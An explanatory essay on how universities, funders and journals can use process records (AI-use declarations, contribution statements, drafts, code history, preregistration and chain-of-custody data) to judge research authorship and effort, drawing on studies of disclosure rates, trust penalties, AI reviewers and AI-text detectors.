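An examiner who questions a candidate about finished work has to infer from her answers how she did it. Universities, funders and journals can also ask for a process record, meaning evidence from the work itself, such as drafts, notebooks, code history or a statement of who contributed what. How easily an author can fake such a record depends largely on whether anyone else made or stored it at the time. The table lists these records from easiest to hardest to fake.

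| Record | Mainly evidence of | How an AI agent could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of AI use | Authorship | Write a sentence |
| Contribution statement | Authorship | Write a plausible division of labour |
| Draft and keystroke history | Effort | Type into the document, with pauses and corrections |
| Code history or dated notebook | Effort and quality | Leave one behind as it works |
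| Preregistered plan | Quality | Write the plan, or 20 of them |
| Raw data with a chain of custody | Quality | Invent a data file, but not the copy that a hospital or archive holds |

### What authors declare

Most publishers now ask authors to declare their use of AI. Blake (2026), in *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act*, describes a tracker of the policies of 50 publishers and societies, 45 of which require a declaration.

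Few authors seem to comply with disclosure rules. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. The rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, when they estimate that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. In a larger set of 5.2 million papers, AI use grew about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one, though some of the policies may have been too new to have an effect.

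The 0.1% is probably too low, because He and Bu counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments, while some journals ask for them in a separate section or in the cover letter. Their sample also includes papers from early 2023, when fewer authors used AI. Still, *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) reports a similar gap between disclosure and use from a different source. Of about 2.6 million articles from 2024 in a large index, 1,551 had a visible disclosure, while more than 10% may have involved a language model.

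Authors disclose AI use more often when they have to answer a direct question about it. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) covers 49 medical journals that made such a question compulsory in April 2024. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examines the computer science conferences EMNLP and ICLR. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) examines the statements in 160 submissions to the next ICLR, which had made a section on AI use mandatory.

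| Papers | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| 25,114 submissions to medical journals, April–November 2024 | 5.7% |
| Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | 40% |
| Submissions to ICLR 2026 | 64% |
| 160 submissions to ICLR 2027 | 100% |

The mandatory section explains only part of this pattern, because computer scientists also tend to be more open about using AI than researchers in many other fields. The medical journals had a compulsory question, but their disclosure rate was only 5.7%, even though surveys from around that time found that 50–76% of researchers used AI in their work.

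Many declarations also leave out what readers most want to know. The 109 computer scientists in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey thought disclosure most necessary when AI had generated synthetic data, developed a theory or proposed hypotheses, and least necessary when it had helped with titles, structure or references. Yet the 13,867 statements the two researchers analysed most often reported polishing text and editing code. Respondents also expected authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but authors didn't do so in 98% of the EMNLP statements and 77% of the ICLR ones. Leysen and colleagues found statements too vague to show how much AI had helped. For example, "Assist with writing this paper" could mean correcting the grammar or drafting the whole paper.

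Munger's experience as a reviewer suggests that journals do little about missing or incomplete declarations. In December 2026 he described being asked, over two months, to review three papers he judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required authors to declare their use of AI, but the authors had either declared nothing or understated what it had done. Munger wrote to the editors each time, and they said he could raise the matter in his review but that they would take no other action. Some said their publisher had ruled out formal enforcement. He recognised the papers by their prose, so he may have misjudged one, but the editors' replies are worrying either way.

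### What honesty costs

Authors have a reason to stay silent about using AI if readers think less of people who admit to it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann tested this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. They found that people who disclosed AI use were consistently trusted less, whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, but that people lost even more trust when someone else exposed them.

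Whether an author loses less trust by disclosing her use of a language model or by staying silent depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in her by 2 points and exposure lowers it by 5. She loses less on average by staying silent if the chance of exposure is below 2/5, or 40%. If editors ignore undeclared use even when a reviewer reports it, the chance is probably much lower than that.

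Experiments on research writing are more encouraging. In *Man vs. machine* (Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2026), 366 people in 11 countries, most of them highly educated, read a blog post about a research paper. The researchers randomly varied who had written the post and who readers thought had written it. Readers rated AI-written posts slightly lower, but almost all of the difference disappeared when they knew that AI had written them. Both results were statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

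In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 readers with machine-learning training three versions of the same abstracts. A person wrote one, a model edited another, and a model wrote the third from the full paper. Readers were confident they could tell the versions apart, but they could not do so reliably, and they liked the model-edited version best. Readers who knew how each version was produced rated all three higher than readers who had to guess.

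Disclosure may hurt authors when readers would otherwise assume a person did the work and help them when readers already suspect AI, which could explain these mixed results. If so, the penalty may shrink as unassisted papers become rare. None of these experiments tested that explanation, and Leysen and colleagues know of no study on whether a declaration alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper.

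They did test AI reviewers. They took 150 of the ICLR submissions, changed only the statement about AI use, and had six AI reviewers rate the different versions. Admitting to AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any reviewer's ratings, compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. All six gave lower ratings on average when AI had supposedly done everything. Three also gave significantly lower ratings when an AI agent had supposedly planned and run the experiments and drafted the text, with the authors reviewing each step.

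In a simulation where one AI reviewer chose the papers, disclosing the use of an agent could get an accepted paper rejected. For the reviewers with a significant penalty, disclosure raised the share of accepted papers that were then rejected by 8–18 percentage points, compared with a second review alone. Most real authors write that AI "assisted" them, which could describe any share of the work. An author who plainly describes what her agent did may therefore do worse than one who used an agent in the same way but described it vaguely.

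Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that penalising disclosure leads to concealment. They cite an experiment in which only about a fifth of the people who wrote with a model mentioned it. They would judge results by whether they are correct, new and useful, so that nobody gains by hiding how a result was produced. Job applicants would still have a reason to hide how much AI did, because hiring committees judge the applicant as well as the results.

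### Checking declarations with a detector

Munger suggests that journals could run every article through Pangram, the detector used at *Organization Science*. He thinks it is almost always right about ordinary AI prose, though skilled users can probably evade it.

Other detectors make more mistakes. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the detector Originality.AI on 7,251 articles from a medical journal. It flagged none from January 2022 and 11.3% of those from March 2025. Only 3.1% of the flagged articles disclosed AI help with writing. But in the months before AI tools were common, the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles, and most of these were probably false alarms. It also missed nine of the 15 articles that disclosed such help, though some may have contained less AI text than it was designed to detect.

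Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, 100 of them largely AI-written. A detector that catches 40% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others will flag 40 AI-written papers and 18 human-written ones, so nearly a third of its flags will be wrong. The US Office of Research Integrity oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research. In guidance dated 14 August 2026 on its *Guidance Documents* page, it advises universities that proving misconduct takes more than a detector's result.

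Even a perfect detector would miss much of what matters, because it examines only the wording. The computer scientists in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey cared most about AI's part in hypotheses, theories and data, which an author can describe in her own words even if AI helped produce them. Journals also can't easily check which model an author used, because current classifiers struggle to tell different models' text apart, as Geng and colleagues found. Munger's colleague Drew Dimmery worries that once journals build a detector into their procedures, they will keep it long after it stops working well.

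### Who answers for the paper

Journals refuse to list AI as an author because authors have to take responsibility for their work. Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which requires every author to have contributed substantially, helped to write or revise the paper, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for it. A language model could arguably do the first two. But Longwoods' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, adapted from the ICMJE's rules, explains that a model can't be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality.

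Human authors remain responsible for their work, however much of it they delegate. Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* calls this responsibility "non‑transferable" and expects authors to check AI output for errors and plagiarism. The publisher lets authors use AI to polish language and, with more oversight, to suggest methods, but forbids them to present AI-generated hypotheses or conclusions as their own.

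These rules settle who takes the blame for an error, but not who deserves credit for a discovery. A researcher who has checked a proof can honestly accept responsibility for it even if an agent found it. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that she can no longer do so when agents produce more than she can check. She can still sign the paper, but her signature doesn't show that anyone has read it carefully.

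A contribution statement gives more information about credit, because it lists who designed the study, collected the data, analysed it and so on. Its main safeguard is that co-authors can object to a false claim. Journals add little to this safeguard. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* makes authors responsible for deciding whether everyone on the list qualifies, and says editors should leave disputes to the institution where the work took place.

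A sole author has no colleague to contradict her account of the work, and Gusev and Bernal Neira cite evidence that the long decline in solo papers stopped in late 2022 and has partly reversed. Even when co-authors are honest, "performed the analysis" could describe three months of programming or an afternoon of prompting. A committee would learn more from a statement that credited people with specific contributions, such as noticing that the control group was unsuitable, because the committee could then ask that person how she noticed.

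### Drafts, code and notebooks

Many word processors keep earlier versions of a document, and some programs record every keystroke. If 3,000 words appear in a document at once, the author probably pasted them in, though she may have written them elsewhere. If the text grows gradually, somebody spent time typing it. But an author can retype a 6,000-word machine-written paper in two and a half hours at 40 words a minute, which is little time to spend on a publication. An AI agent that controls her computer could do the typing overnight.

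Editing time can be informative when nobody is trying to fake it, as with the freelancers who got more offers when they spent longer editing. If employers started asking for editing times, applicants could inflate them by leaving the file open.

Researchers who write software often store it in a system such as Git, which records each change with a name and a date. The history can show which approaches failed and whether the author tried many analyses before reporting one. However, Git takes the name and date from the author's computer, and she can rewrite both. If she uploads the work to a hosting service, the service's log of when it received each version is harder to alter.

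An agent can create a real history of this kind while it works, so it doesn't need to fake one. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents left research notes, code, proofs and drafts. A dishonest researcher who put her name on files like these would have a detailed and mostly accurate record of work she hadn't done. A laboratory notebook has the same weakness unless a colleague watches the work and signs the pages.

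Such records are more useful for judging the result. A reader who knows that an agent tried 40 versions of a model can be suitably sceptical of the one that worked, whoever started the agent. Gusev and Bernal Neira want records to show what someone checked, how, and what they found, which is more helpful than only stating that the authors used AI.

### Plans and data that someone else holds

To preregister a study, a researcher deposits her hypotheses and planned analysis with a registry before she collects the data. The registry sets the date, so she can't easily change her prediction after seeing the result. Preregistration is evidence of the study's quality, but not of effort or authorship, since a model can write the plan in a minute.

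Cheap writing also makes preregistration easier to abuse. Suppose a researcher registers 20 plans, each to test for an effect that doesn't exist, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one appears to succeed is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A researcher can preregister several plans, publish the one whose prediction held up and never mention the others. A registry can prevent this by showing readers all of her plans, as long as she can't register under several names. It is harder to stop her from analysing existing data first and registering her "prediction" afterwards. Preregistration is therefore much stronger evidence for a new experiment than for a study of data that anyone can download.

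Raw data are hardest to fake when they come with a chain of custody, meaning a record of everyone who has held them since collection. Suppose a study uses blood tests from 500 patients. A model can invent a spreadsheet of results, but it can't put matching entries into the hospital's records without access to them. If the hospital sends a copy straight to an archive, the researcher can't quietly change the numbers later.

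Universities usually take custody of data only when they suspect misconduct. The Office of Research Integrity's *Research Records Guidance* (2025) covers how to keep the evidence they seize. By then a researcher may have had years to alter her files, so a chain of custody has to begin when she collects the data.

Genuine data show that somebody did the fieldwork or ran the instruments, at least until agents can run laboratories by themselves. But they show little about who had the idea or whether the study was well designed.

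### Paperwork, surveillance and busyness

Keeping these records takes time. In its guidance, Springer Nature asks for the version of each AI tool, the dates of use, the prompts and the extent of the AI's contribution. A researcher who has worked with an agent every day for six months may have thousands of prompts. Researchers publish roughly five million articles a year, so even one hour of record-keeping per article would take about five million hours, or 2,500 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year.

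Keystroke logs also show when people work, how often they stop and what they wrote and then deleted. A professor can probably refuse to hand over such a log, but a doctoral student may feel she can't. Notebooks and raw data can contain patients' details or the names of people who spoke in confidence, so a university that routinely collects these records takes on a duty to protect them.

The subtler risk is that committees will reward people for looking busy. Records of process are a poor measure of effort, because a researcher who solves a problem while walking leaves almost no trace, while an AI agent can quickly make 500 small changes to a program. Even before AI, the time grant applicants put in was unrelated to their success, so there is little reason to start measuring activity such as keystrokes now.

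Committees can avoid most of these drawbacks by asking only shortlisted people for records and basing interview questions on them. A candidate could bring her own notebook or code history to the interview and choose what to show. The panel might ask why she abandoned one method in March and what she would have done if its replacement had failed too. She would have to explain the entries even if an agent had written all of them.
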